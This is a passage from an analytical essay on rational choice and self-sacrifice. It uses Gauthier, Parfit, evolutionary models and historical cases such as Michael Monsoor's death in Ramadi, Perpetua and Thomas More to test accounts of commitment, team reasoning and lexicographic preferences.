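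Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what the farmer should do when she can't be sure that her neighbour also thinks of them as a team. In Bacharach's version, she takes that risk into account and asks which policy would be best for the group. Suppose each farmer thinks as a team member with probability q and otherwise takes extra. Each farmer who takes only a fair share raises the average profit by 0.5, so if both take a fair share whenever they think as team members, the expected average is 1 + q. However small q is, this is better than the average of 1 they would get if both always took extra, so the farmer should take only her share. In Sugden's version, she has reason to do her part only if she has some assurance that her neighbour will do his, much as in Sen's assurance ranking.

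Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what a group can want. Bacharach holds that if an outcome is better for every member, it is better for the group. Sugden allows that a group of friends can prefer to keep going to pubs even if each of them would prefer a wine bar. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes his definition of a team's preference as a ranking "which is revealed in the team's decisions". A preference defined this way can't explain what the team does, just as a revealed preference can't explain one person's choice.

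Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen's claim that people can act on goals that are not their own. According to Peter and Schmid, he argues that the claim makes sense if the goal belongs to a group. The farmer can then act on a goal that belongs to her and her neighbour together, rather than to either of them alone. This argument fits the farmer better than the airline passenger, who has no joint project with the man beside her.

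### What evidence could separate them

Once the farmer has taken her share, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she had a commitment or a strong preference. In Hausman's broad sense of "preference", we don't need to decide, because a commitment can be one source of a person's preferences. Commitment conflicts only with the narrower claim that people choose by consulting a fixed ranking of outcomes. Team reasoning also conflicts with this claim, because in Hi-Lo it leads to a choice that the players' rankings don't determine.

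One way to test the narrower claim is to tell a player what the other has done. If she would defect on learning that he had cooperated, and also on learning that he had defected, she should defect when she doesn't know what he did. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried this with Princeton students in a study published in 1992. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that he had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

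No fixed ranking of the four outcomes explains why cooperation was most common when the students didn't know the other player's choice. Team reasoning explains this somewhat better, since people may find it natural to ask what "we" should do only while both choices are still open. But team reasoning also implies that a player who learns that her partner has cooperated should cooperate too, and most students in that position didn't. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some people act as if their own cooperation could make the other player cooperate, even though they know it can't.

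A defender of fixed rankings could say that there were more than four outcomes, because cooperating with someone whose choice you know is different from cooperating with someone whose choice you don't. He could explain the apples the same way. Boy A would choose the small apple himself but is annoyed when B leaves it for him, which is consistent if "getting the small apple after choosing it" counts as a separate outcome. This may be a fair description of what A cares about. But a theorist who can divide up outcomes after seeing each choice can fit a ranking to anything, so he needs other evidence that A cares about who chose, such as what A says about manners or what he does with other boys.

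Another test is to release someone from an agreement. Suppose the neighbour tells the farmer before the harvest that she need not keep to her share of the water, although he will earn less if she takes extra. If she was only keeping a promise to him, she is now free to take more. If she cares about his income, she still has the same reason not to take it. If she is committed to maintaining the village's sharing arrangement, she may say that the neighbour had no right to release her, because the promise wasn't only to him.

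## A soldier who covers a grenade: whether commitment to a group explains dying for it

The farmer who keeps to her share of the water loses at most some money, but commitment to a group can also lead people to give up their lives. Michael Monsoor, a 25-year-old machine gunner in the Navy SEALs, an American special operations force, died on a rooftop in Ramadi, Iraq, on 29 September 2006.

According to the U.S. Navy's *Summary of Action*, an officer had placed Monsoor between two SEAL snipers in a small position on the roof, and of the three he was closest to the way out. A grenade hit him in the chest and fell to the floor. He jumped up and shouted "grenade", but the other two couldn't get out in time. He then threw himself on the grenade, and it exploded beneath him. He died about 30 minutes later, and both snipers survived.

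His Medal of Honor citation states that "only he could have escaped the blast", and the summary adds that he could have done so easily. If that is right, his death meets the conditions for self-sacrifice, because he acted voluntarily, knew what a grenade does, and could have lived another fifty years.

These documents were written to honour him, so they are not neutral evidence, and nobody could ask him what he had been thinking. They also disagree on details such as whether he saved two teammates, as the citation says, or three and a group of Iraqi soldiers, as the Navy's biography says. A wounded lieutenant quoted in *An American Hero* (2008), by the bomb technicians' association IABTI, said that Monsoor's "only movement was down toward it", which is hard to reconcile with his jumping up first. But the accounts agree that he went towards the grenade, and none suggests that he was trapped.

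If he did shout first, that suggests he did not want a hero's death. The shout gave the others a chance to escape, and if they had escaped, he would have had no reason to cover the grenade.

Monsoor had already risked his life for a teammate in May 2006, when he and another SEAL ran into a street under fire to drag the wounded man to safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dakota Meyer and nine others* quotes Lieutenant Commander Seth Stone, who said that Monsoor's death made sense to him "in keeping with the man I know". Such a remark is easy to make after a death. The rescue is better evidence because it shows what Monsoor was willing to do beforehand.

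### A goal that other goals depend on

One explanation is that people who die this way serve a higher goal, which makes everyone's other goals possible. People can raise families or pursue careers only in a community whose members help one another, so keeping that help going matters more than any single project. Someone who is ready to fight for the person beside her also deserves the same from others and can expect to get it.

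People sometimes offer commitment to a group as an alternative to any theory based on utility. A critic can reply that this explanation counts only against hedonic theories, because a preference ranking can have the community's survival at the top.

The explanation also has trouble with Monsoor's own case. He died, so he couldn't receive the help he had earned. The SEALs would also have gone on cooperating if he had saved himself and two others had died, so the community's survival did not depend on his act. A better version of the argument has to connect one person's sacrifice with what everyone gains from belonging to a group whose members would make it.

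### Ten soldiers and one grenade

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, David Gauthier (1983) argues that even an egoist has a reason to become someone who accepts real losses for the sake of cooperation. In 1967 he had written that it was paradoxical to suppose that considerations of advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage, but in 1983 he said that he had been wrong.

His argument relies on a distinction between parametric and strategic choice. In a parametric choice, the chooser can treat the circumstances as fixed. In Gauthier's example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian isn't there, and Brian will miss it only if his father needs him to deliver pizza. If Brian instead wants to go only if Jane will be there, the choice becomes strategic, because each must predict what the other will predict. A soldier looking at a live grenade faces something close to a parametric choice, since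 the grenade will go off whatever sort of person she is. But her squad has been deciding for months how far to trust her, and those decisions depend on what sort of person she is.

A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her own ends at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when breaking them would serve her better, provided the others are disposed to do the same. Gauthier thinks a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

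Suppose a grenade will land among a squad of ten. If nobody covers it, it will kill four of them at random. If the nearest soldier covers it, only she will die. Each of the ten is equally likely to be nearest.

Each of the ten soldiers has a 4 in 10 chance of dying if none of them is willing to cover the grenade, and a 1 in 10 chance if all of them are. So before anyone knows where the grenade will land, all ten are better off if everyone is willing, even if they care only about their own survival.

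Once the grenade has landed, the soldier nearest to it is no longer better off. Covering it raises her chance of dying from 0.4 to 1, or from 0 to 1 if she could have escaped, as Monsoor could.

A soldier who only pretends to be willing does better still. If the grenade lands nearest to somebody else, that soldier covers it and she survives. One time in ten it lands nearest to her, she doesn't cover it, and she has a 0.4 chance of being among the four who die. Her overall risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Each of the other nine now has a risk of 0.14, because they may also die when she fails to act.

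Pretending pays however many of the others are willing:

| Others who are willing | Her risk if she is willing | Her risk if she only pretends |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The difference is always 0.06, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Each soldier reduces her own risk by pretending, but if they all pretend, each has a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

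### Why the squad must be able to tell

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) describes Gauthier as answering that people are "translucent". They can't always hide their intentions, so others sometimes see what they intend and leave them out.

Suppose that willing soldiers serve together, and that any pretender they expose has to serve in a squad where nobody covers grenades. If they expose a pretender with probability d, the pretender's risk is 0.4d + 0.04(1 − d), or 0.04 + 0.36d. This is more than a willing soldier's risk of 0.1 if d is more than one sixth, so honesty can be the safer policy even if the squad isn't very good at judging character.

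Honesty is less attractive if the squad also rejects some willing soldiers by mistake. If it rejects one in ten, and a rejected soldier covers no grenades for people who wouldn't cover one for her, a willing soldier's overall risk rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. Pretending is then the worse policy only if d is more than one quarter.

Monsoor's teammates probably did better than this. The White House's *President Bush Attends Medal of Honor Ceremony* (2008) records that fewer than a third of those who begin SEAL training become SEALs, and that Monsoor's platoon came under attack on 75% of its missions. It is hard to fake courage in those conditions. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that Gauthier does not specify how people would acquire a disposition that constrains their later choices. Training may fill this gap, since armies put a lot of effort into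 producing such a disposition.

The argument still depends on the doubtful assumption that the soldiers will face grenades whomever they serve with. A real army may send an unreliable soldier to a supply depot, where her risk is far below 0.1, so a soldier who cared only about surviving would be glad to be found unreliable. Monsoor volunteered for a dangerous job, so he must have wanted something besides safety before any agreement about grenades could have appealed to him.

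The other assumption is that everyone is equally likely to be nearest. If a soldier's usual post puts her nearest half the time, her risk of dying is 0.5 when everyone is willing to cover the grenade and 0.4 when nobody is, so she has no selfish reason to agree to the arrangement. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier's thesis is about being disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme. An arrangement that leaves one soldier worse off than having none would not be a fair scheme, but her unit may have such an arrangement.

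### When a useful disposition becomes fatal

Even if being willing to cover a grenade is in a soldier's interests, covering one may not be. On the standard theory of self-interest, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Parfit takes Gauthier to apply this test only to dispositions, and to count an act as rational if it results from a disposition that passes. Parfit objects that a disposition can be worth having, and worth some trouble to acquire, even though acting on it would be irrational.

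In Parfit's main example, two people live on a desert island and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which normally makes it pointless to threaten him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition, he will refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational.

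He later revised his view, and Parfit suggests that he would have to revise it again. The three versions are:

- It is rational to act on a disposition if you had good reason to think that acquiring it would make your life go better.
- It is rational if you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better.
- It is rational if you have reason to think that having it now is making your life go better.

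In the squad's case, the first version requires the nearest soldier to cover the grenade. The second requires her to cover it if the arrangement has already saved her life, for example because a squadmate covered a grenade for her last month. But if the arrangement has never done her any good, she may let the grenade go off. This is an odd result, since the people around her are in the same danger either way. Under the third version, she should not cover it, because the disposition is about to kill her. The third version also permits people to break any promise they can break secretly and to their own advantage, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

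Gauthier gave another reply in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. He argued that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that such a policy succeeds because of the disposition to follow it, and that the acts are only unwelcome side effects of that disposition. This is true of the soldier, at least as far as her own interests go. She has been safer because her squadmates knew she was willing to cover a grenade, but by the time one lands, she has nothing more to gain from being willing.

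Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they believed his theory. An early form of this argument assumed the standard theory and concluded from it that people should believe Gauthier's. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to this version. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two contradict each other, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what follows from it.

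Parfit's objection seems right, and it shows that self-interest can't justify the act at the moment of acting. But Monsoor may still have acted rationally. If he cared more about his teammates' lives than his own, covering the grenade was a sensible way to get what he wanted.

The disposition to cover grenades in Gauthier's argument could be a mechanism that makes a soldier act against her preferences, as a trained reflex might, or a change in her preferences, so that she comes to care more about her squad than about surviving. In the second case she has no conflict to resolve when the grenade lands. But she is no longer the selfish person Gauthier addressed, and his argument explains only why a selfish person might have wanted to become like her. A team reasoner doesn't need the argument, because covering the grenade is her part in what is best for the ten of them.

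### Whether rescuers stop to think

If Monsoor acted on a reflex, he may not have weighed his life against anyone else's. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) looked for evidence of deliberation among winners of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks with their lives to save someone else.

Rand and Epstein collected press interviews in which 51 medallists described how they decided to act. They recruited people online to rate the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, the raters also rated 25 statements from other people about relying on intuition and 25 about reasoning carefully. The medallists' statements averaged 2.61, close to the 2.84 for the intuitive statements and far from the 6.23 for the reasoned ones. A computer analysis showed a similar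 pattern, with words connected with holding oneself back appearing in 13.5% of the medallists' statements, 8% of the intuitive ones and 40% of the reasoned ones.

Rand and Epstein checked whether the rescuers didn't deliberate because they had no time, by asking another group to estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and rescuers with more time did not describe their decisions as significantly more reasoned.

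Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery and attacked him at once. He called it instinct, but he also remembered thinking that the man could kill him. So a person can act quickly and still know the risk, as self-sacrifice requires. He compared his reaction to feeling that "nobody in my platoon" would come under attack without his doing something, and added that someone else would do the same for his daughter. He seems to have thought of the people in the bakery as a group who owed one another protection, though he had made no agreement with them.

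The evidence has serious limits, several of which Rand and Epstein acknowledge. Only some medallists give interviews, and newspapers choose what to print. People may misremember a frightening event, or say "I just did it" out of modesty. The study also leaves out rescuers who died, who are the ones most like Monsoor. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 medallists in 2016 died. Nobody interviewed people who had stood by in similar emergencies, either. If bystanders also didn't stop to think, intuition doesn't explain why some people help.

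The results are also less relevant to soldiers than they may appear, because the Carnegie rules exclude anyone responsible for the victim's safety. Monsoor had a duty to protect his platoon and had trained for it.

A quick act can also depend on a decision made years earlier. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* discusses Frost, one of the people who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. He said that while growing up in South Africa he had trained himself to override his fear when someone needed help. If his account is accurate, he had already decided what he would do and did not have to decide during the attack.

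This makes it unlikely that most rescuers are adding up future pleasures and pains. A hedonist could still say that they felt sudden distress and acted to end it. Commitment explains their actions more easily, because a commitment is supposed to settle in advance what to do. But a reflex the person had never endorsed would look much the same to an observer, and it would not express a commitment or any other value.

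Rand and Epstein suggest that such reflexes come from daily life. Helping friends and colleagues usually benefits the helper in the long run, so it becomes automatic, and people sometimes help even in emergencies where doing so may kill them. This resembles Gauthier's account of a disposition that is useful on the whole and occasionally disastrous, except that nobody has to choose the reflex.

### How evolution could favour dying for others

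Natural selection seems to work against a willingness to die, because the dead have no more children. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how it could favour self-sacrifice among relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping will spread if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipients gain, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average they are to carry the same gene. For full siblings r is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth.

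Suppose that everyone on the roof would have gone on to have two children. By dying to save two people, Monsoor loses two children and the people he saves gain four. If they were his brothers, rb would be 0.5 × 4 = 2, which only equals the cost. He would have to save three brothers, or nine cousins, for the gene to spread. Nothing suggests that his teammates were his relatives, so r was probably close to zero, and by this calculation no number of them would have been enough. Our ancestors may usually have fought beside relatives, and modern soldiers may react to comrades as if they were brothers, but Hamilton's rule does not show that this happened.

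Another explanation is competition between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group has 80 brave members and 20 timid ones, and a neighbouring group has 20 brave and 80 timid. They fight, and a tenth of the brave members on each side die, but none of the timid. The brave fall from 80% to about 78% of the first group, and from 20% to about 18% of the second. But if the first group wins, drives out the second and fills its territory with the same mix of people as its own survivors, the brave rise from half of the whole population to about 78%. Bravery spreads because groups with more brave members win, even though it puts those members at a disadvantage within their own group.

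In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles developed a model of this kind, in which people differ in two ways. Altruists, unlike non-altruists, give something up to benefit their own group. Parochial people, unlike tolerant people, avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke conflicts with them. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that the model predicts populations will swing between peaceful periods in which most people are tolerant non-altruists and warlike periods in which parochial altruists are more common. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) trace the idea back to Darwin in *Parochial Altruism*.

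Choi and Bowles meant the model to describe genetic evolution, but Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find this implausible because of the extra assumptions it needs. The model may do better as a description of how people's preferences change over a lifetime or a few generations. To test this version, Böhm and colleagues measured altruism and parochialism separately in five studies with 1,121 participants. They described a person's preferences with the formula

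u = x + αi + γo,

where x is her own payoff, i is the payoff of someone in her group and o is the payoff of an outsider. The numbers α and γ show how much she cares about each of them.

In one study, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could keep some money or spend it in a way that helped fellow fans and hurt the other side. Those who cared more about other members of their group spent more, and so did those who favoured their group more strongly over outsiders. Each preference helped predict spending even when the researchers controlled for the other. But the two preferences, age and gender together explained only 12% of the variation in spending. Across the studies, how strongly people favoured their own group also depended on which outsiders they were dealing with, which the existing models do not predict.

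Giving up a little money to annoy Schalke fans is a much smaller sacrifice than the soldier's death on the roof. *Cooperation and conflict*, a field study in Northern Ireland, similarly points out that research on groups in conflict often measures cooperation that need not reduce how many children anyone has in their lifetime.

The formula does help to separate two possible motives for dying for a group: love of its members and hostility to outsiders. Covering the grenade did nothing to the insurgents, so o stayed the same and γ didn't matter. If we count both snipers and value each life equally, Monsoor would prefer to die if 2α is more than 1, that is, if he cared about each teammate more than half as much as about himself. He could have made that choice without hating anyone. Even if Choi and Bowles were right that love of one's own group and hostility to others evolved together, one person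 can have the first without the second.

### Where a disposition comes from and what its bearer values

An evolutionary explanation of Monsoor's act would account for where his motives came from, without implying that he was trying to spread his genes or help his group win wars. A person may like sugar because it kept her ancestors alive, but she eats a cake because she wants the cake, not because she is trying to stay alive. Sober and Wilson's argument about parents relies on the same distinction, since selection could have produced caring parents through more than one motive.

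Gauthier's argument is also about how commitments originate. Like Alexander in Rigoli's model, a recruit might adopt a goal for its rewards and then pursue it even when doing so makes her worse off. She might accept the rule about grenades because it makes her safer, and two years later care about her squad so much that she hardly considers her own safety.

So we can't tell from evolution, or from the advantages of belonging to a loyal squad, whether Monsoor acted out of commitment to his unit, love for two particular men, or training so thorough that he had no time to want anything. His rescue of a teammate in May is consistent with all three. It would help to know whom else he would have died for. According to the Navy's biography, eight Iraqi soldiers shared his position that day. If he would have covered the grenade for them alone, without knowing them well, that would suggest a commitment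 to protecting whoever served beside him, whereas love would better explain a willingness to do it only for his friends.

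## Martyrs who refuse to recant: reward, absolute priority or a limit on what they can do

Michael Monsoor had a few seconds to act and died within the hour, so he left no account of his reasons. Martyrs often spend weeks or months in prison, where officials offer to spare them and relatives beg them to accept, and some write about it. Admirers preserved most of these writings, which is a reason for caution, but we can still learn much from them about what the martyrs refused to do and why.

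### Perpetua before the governor

In 203 the Roman authorities in Carthage arrested several people who were preparing for baptism. One was Vibia Perpetua, a well-born woman of about 22 who was nursing a baby son. In *The Martyrdom of Saints Perpetua and Felicitas*, a translation of the surviving account, her father brings the baby to her hearing and begs her to have pity on him. The governor, Hilarianus, asks her to "offer the sacrifice for the welfare of the emperors". She answers, "I will not," and says she is a Christian. Hilarianus condemned the group to the wild beasts, and they died in the arena on 7 March.

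She could probably have saved herself. About ninety years earlier, the emperor Trajan had told a governor to pardon anyone who denied being a Christian and proved it by worshipping the Roman gods.

Medieval Sourcebook's *The Passion of Saints Perpetua and Felicity* describes the account as "apparently historical" and attributes sections 3 to 10 to Perpetua. Scholars generally accept that attribution, according to the Mystagogy Resource Center (2017), though other people may have edited her words. An editor who claimed to be an eyewitness added the death scenes. He wanted to strengthen his readers' faith, so Perpetua's report of her own hearing is better evidence than his report of how bravely she died.

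### Thomas More's silence

In April 1534 Thomas More, a lawyer and former Lord Chancellor of England, refused to swear an oath that Henry VIII required of his subjects. More was willing to swear to the succession of Henry's children by Anne Boleyn, but the oath also rejected the pope's authority. Henry imprisoned him in the Tower of London. The National Archives' *The treason of Sir Thomas More* explains that a new Treason Act, in force from February 1535, made it treason to deny the king's titles, including supreme head of the Church of England. More would not say whether he accepted that title.

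More was tried on 1 July 1535. Agora Foundation's *The Trial and Execution of Sir Thomas More* reprints a newsletter that circulated in Paris a month later, in which the judges tell him that he can still hope for pardon if he repents. According to Tudor Times' *Thomas More*, he defended himself as a lawyer would, arguing that he had only refused to speak and that English law takes silence to mean consent. But Richard Rich, the solicitor-general, testified that More had denied the king's title in a conversation in the Tower, and the jury convicted him. More waited until after the verdict to say what he thought of the king's claim to head the Church. He was executed five days later.

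The record of the trial is disputed. The main source for More's accusation of perjury against Rich is William Roper, More's son-in-law, who wrote about twenty years later. Since 1964 historians have generally accepted Duncan Derrett's view that the jury convicted More only on the charge supported by Rich's testimony, but Kelly, Karlin and Wegemer challenge it in their book on the trial. A report from 1719, reproduced by Famous Trials, gives a different date, 7 May. These disputes don't affect the main facts. More refused the oath, kept silent for over a year, and could probably have lived if he had submitted.

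### Reward after death

A Christian who expects to go to heaven might accept death for the same reason a student gives up her evenings for a degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of Perpetua's life is worth 40 to her, the pain of the arena is worth −10, and heaven is worth 1,000. Suppose she also thinks she has a 95% chance of heaven if she dies as a martyr and a 60% chance if she sacrifices to the gods and repents later.

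- Dying is worth 0.95 × 1,000 − 10 = 940.
- Sacrificing is worth 0.6 × 1,000 + 40 = 640.

She should therefore die. But if she thought repentance would give her a 91% chance of heaven, sacrificing would be worth 950, and she should sacrifice. Martyrdom is worth the loss of 50 only if it improves her chances of heaven by more than five percentage points.

If heaven is an infinite reward, as Christians usually thought, the calculation no longer favours dying over sacrificing and repenting, because a 60% chance of an infinite reward is also worth an infinite amount. Even a tiny chance would be worth more than any earthly life. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue for believing in God. Repentance was also a realistic plan, since about fifty years after Perpetua's death the bishops around Carthage began readmitting Christians who had given in to persecution,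 once they had done penance.

We could repair the reasoning by saying that a person should choose whichever act gives her the best chance of an infinite reward. Then a one-in-a-billion difference in that chance would outweigh any amount of torture, and almost every believer should have refused to sacrifice. But many did sacrifice, and the church historian Eusebius wrote that some bishops in Palestine gave way at once out of terror. Perhaps fear overcame them before they could calculate anything, but we would then need another theory, besides infinite rewards, to predict who will die.

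In *The Martyrs*, a chapter of his 1996 book on the rise of Christianity, the sociologist Rodney Stark explains martyrdom by finite rewards, many of them in this life. Earlier social scientists had thought martyrs must be mentally ill, and in 1931 Donald Riddle argued that they enjoyed pain. Stark replies that martyrs chose rationally under uncertainty. Nobody can check whether heaven exists, so people judge the promise of it by how confident other believers seem, and a martyr in a committed church is surrounded by confident people.

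Some martyrs also received a great deal of honour before they died. When Ignatius, the bishop of Antioch, travelled to his execution in Rome in the early second century, crowds of Christians came out to meet him along the way. He wrote ahead to beg the Christians in Rome not to obtain a pardon for him. Other prisoners had admiring visitors who brought them food. After the Romans burned Polycarp, the bishop of Smyrna, in about 156, his followers gathered his bones and met every year to celebrate the day of his death.

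Stark adds that few people faced the choice. He cites the historian W. H. C. Frend's estimate that the Romans killed "hundreds, not thousands" of Christians, and says that officials usually singled out bishops and other prominent people, who had the most honour to gain. *The cult of martyrs* goes further and argues that Christian martyrs wanted veneration in this world, not a reward in the next. Its main evidence is that more people sought martyrdom in the Roman Empire and in Muslim Spain than the church wanted.

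This theory fits Ignatius well. Unlike him, Perpetua wasn't a bishop, and she hadn't even been baptised when the Romans arrested her. But her companions admired her, and her visions suggest that she also expected heaven. In one, a shepherd gave her a morsel of cheese, and she woke with a sweet taste in her mouth and concluded that she was going to die. The theory fits More much less well. He had the afterlife in mind, since he wrote to his daughter that swearing the oath would put his soul in danger of damnation. But he later told her that he drew back from offering himself for death because he had not lived a holy enough life, and he did his best to avoid the honour that Ignatius asked for.

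Stark could say that More had different preferences. He says his theory does not make people selfish, citing Mother Teresa, who found helping the poor rewarding. But if "reward" covers whatever a person cares about, the theory is a version of the preference account, and it fits the bishops who gave in as well as those who didn't. It makes predictions only when Stark names the rewards, such as a crowd along the road.

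### A resistance fighter without religion

The hope of heaven cannot explain martyrs who don't believe in it. Jacques Decour was the pen name of Daniel Decourdemanche, a novelist and teacher of German in Paris who joined the Communist Party in 1936. He helped to run two underground reviews under the German occupation (Tamburini, 2016, *Jacques Decour, le visage oublié de la Résistance*). Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Daniel Decourdemanche* dates his arrest to 17 February 1942. A firing squad shot him at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris, on 30 May, when he was 32.

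The history site Executed Today has a translation of the letter he wrote to his parents that morning. He tells them that he has "no religion" and thinks of himself as a leaf that falls from a tree to make soil. He says the quality of the soil will depend on the quality of the leaves, and he puts his hopes in the young people of France. He still sounds like someone with things to live for. In his cell he had planned a novel and imagined the meals he would eat with his family when he got out, and he added a note telling his little daughter to work hard at the piano.

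Missak Manouchian, an Armenian poet who led a group of mostly foreign-born resistance fighters, wrote to his wife on the day of his execution in February 1944. He told her he was sure that the French people would honour the group's memory (*The Farewell Letters of the Manouchian Group*, trans. Abidor, 2016). He neither mentioned nor denied an afterlife, so Decour's case is clearer.

Manouchian's letter gives some support to the idea that martyrs want to be remembered, but he also urges his wife to marry someone else and have a child. He would experience neither her happiness nor the honour, so both are like the college education that Overvold's father wanted for his sons. A hedonist can say only that thinking about the future comforted these men. It probably did, but the courts had already sentenced them by then, so the comfort doesn't explain why they had risked their lives.

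These men differ from Perpetua, who could have saved herself by sacrificing. Nothing suggests that anyone offered to spare Decour on the morning he died. His choices came earlier, when he published the reviews and perhaps again under interrogation. The poet Louis Aragon later praised his "silence d'acier" (silence of steel). We don't know whether Decour could have saved himself by talking, but if he could, his silence was the equivalent of Perpetua's refusal to sacrifice. Manouchian believed that one man had saved himself by naming others, and refused to forgive "the man who betrayed us to redeem his skin". At the least, Decour shows that someone can accept a high risk of death for a cause without expecting an afterlife.

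### Faith before comfort

Another explanation is that martyrs put one thing ahead of everything else. Economists call a ranking lexicographic if it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Suppose we score each outcome from 0 to 1 for faith, f, and from 0 to 1 for comfort, c. Someone who gives faith absolute priority prefers (f, c) to (f′, c′) if and only if

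f > f′, or f = f′ and c > c′.

A martyr who gives faith absolute priority over comfort would rather have a faith level of 0.51 with no comfort than 0.5 with every comfort. She still likes comfort, and takes it whenever doing so doesn't reduce her faith.

Such a ranking can be complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function that gives each option a single number can represent it.

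1. Suppose some function u did represent the ranking. At any given level of faith, full comfort is better than none, so u(f, 1) is greater than u(f, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. Every outcome with more faith is better than every outcome with less, so the gaps for different levels of faith never overlap.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so every level of faith has a fraction of its own.
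4. But we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that we cannot do this with all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are more levels of faith than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

The result depends on faith having a continuous range of levels. If faith depends only on whether Perpetua sacrifices, it has two levels. Her ranking can then be represented by 2f + c, because any outcome in which she stays faithful scores at least 2 and any in which she sacrifices scores at most 1.

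These numbers no longer represent her preferences when she has to consider risk. Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. The soldier in our first example was indifferent when the gamble gave her a 0.8 chance of her best outcome. For Perpetua, let A be staying faithful and going free, B staying faithful and dying, and C sacrificing and going free. If faith has absolute priority, she prefers B to a gamble with any chance of C. She still chooses death when the chance of A is 99.9999%, and chooses A only when it is certain. No gamble between A and C makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity.

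The economist Peter Bernholz used lexicographic preferences to describe what he called supreme values, which believers place ahead of everything else, including their own lives and sometimes the lives of others. In *Supreme Values as the Basis for Terror* (2004), he applied the idea to ideologies whose followers are willing to kill. Lexicographic preferences explain why threats and bribes don't work on such people. They also allow for a martyr losing something, because her ranking still includes the comfort she gives up.

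Taken literally, though, absolute priority requires people to avoid even tiny risks to their faith, and few martyrs seem to have lived like that. Perpetua writes that she worried terribly about her son until she got permission to keep him in the prison with her, and that the prison then felt like a palace. If avoiding any chance of giving in had mattered more to her than comfort, she should have sent him away, because he was the best argument her father and the governor had for recanting. Perhaps she was certain that nothing could change her mind. But plenty of believers who would never deny their faith for money still live in places where they might lose it. They refuse to deny it, but they don't try to minimise the chance that they ever will. Experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money, have since tested how firm such refusals are.

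### "I can do no other"

According to tradition, Martin Luther told an imperial assembly in 1521, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He was physically able to say that he recanted, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) that Luther could not bring himself to want to do so. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but he may hate the craving and wish it would go away. Someone in Luther's position doesn't want to overcome his unwillingness to recant, because he cares about what it protects.

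Frankfurt later gave the example of a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't act on this ranking of her options, though she hasn't noticed any new reason or changed her mind about the old ones.

Bernard Williams approached the same phenomenon with the idea of ground projects, the projects that give a person a reason to go on living. If Perpetua's faith was one, she could have survived only by giving up part of what she wanted to live for. This makes her refusal easier to understand but doesn't predict it, because people can have several ground projects, and raising her son might well have been another.

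Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), explains obligation by practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a parent, a soldier or a Christian can be such a description. Each identity rules out certain acts, and someone who does them anyway gives up being that person, which may seem to her as bad as dying. Perpetua said something similar when her father was trying to change her mind. She pointed to a jug and asked whether he could call it anything else. He said no, and she replied that she could not call herself anything but a Christian either.

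The editor describes another refusal at the gate of the arena, where the guards wanted the prisoners to dress as priests and priestesses of pagan gods. Perpetua objected that they had come freely so that nobody could make them do such things, and the officer gave way. The prisoners had already accepted death, and the costumes would not have made it worse. If the story is true, they were willing to suffer whatever the Romans did to them but not to take part in pagan worship.

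More's long silence lets us compare a limit of this kind with a goal. If he had wanted to do as much as possible for the pope's authority, he should have denounced the king's title while people were still deciding whether to accept it, since a famous former chancellor would have had an audience. If he had mainly wanted a martyr's reward, he could have had it in 1534 with a single sentence. He did neither, and he told his daughter that he did not condemn the conscience of anyone who swore. The British Library's *The execution of Sir Thomas More* quotes him telling his questioners, "I say none harm, I think none harm."

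A limit on his actions explains Thomas More's conduct better than a goal does. A goal gives someone a reason to bring about as much of something as he can, whereas a limit rules out one act and leaves him free to pursue his other goals in any other way. More refused to swear the oath, but he used all his legal skill to stay alive. He spoke out once the verdict had made silence useless.

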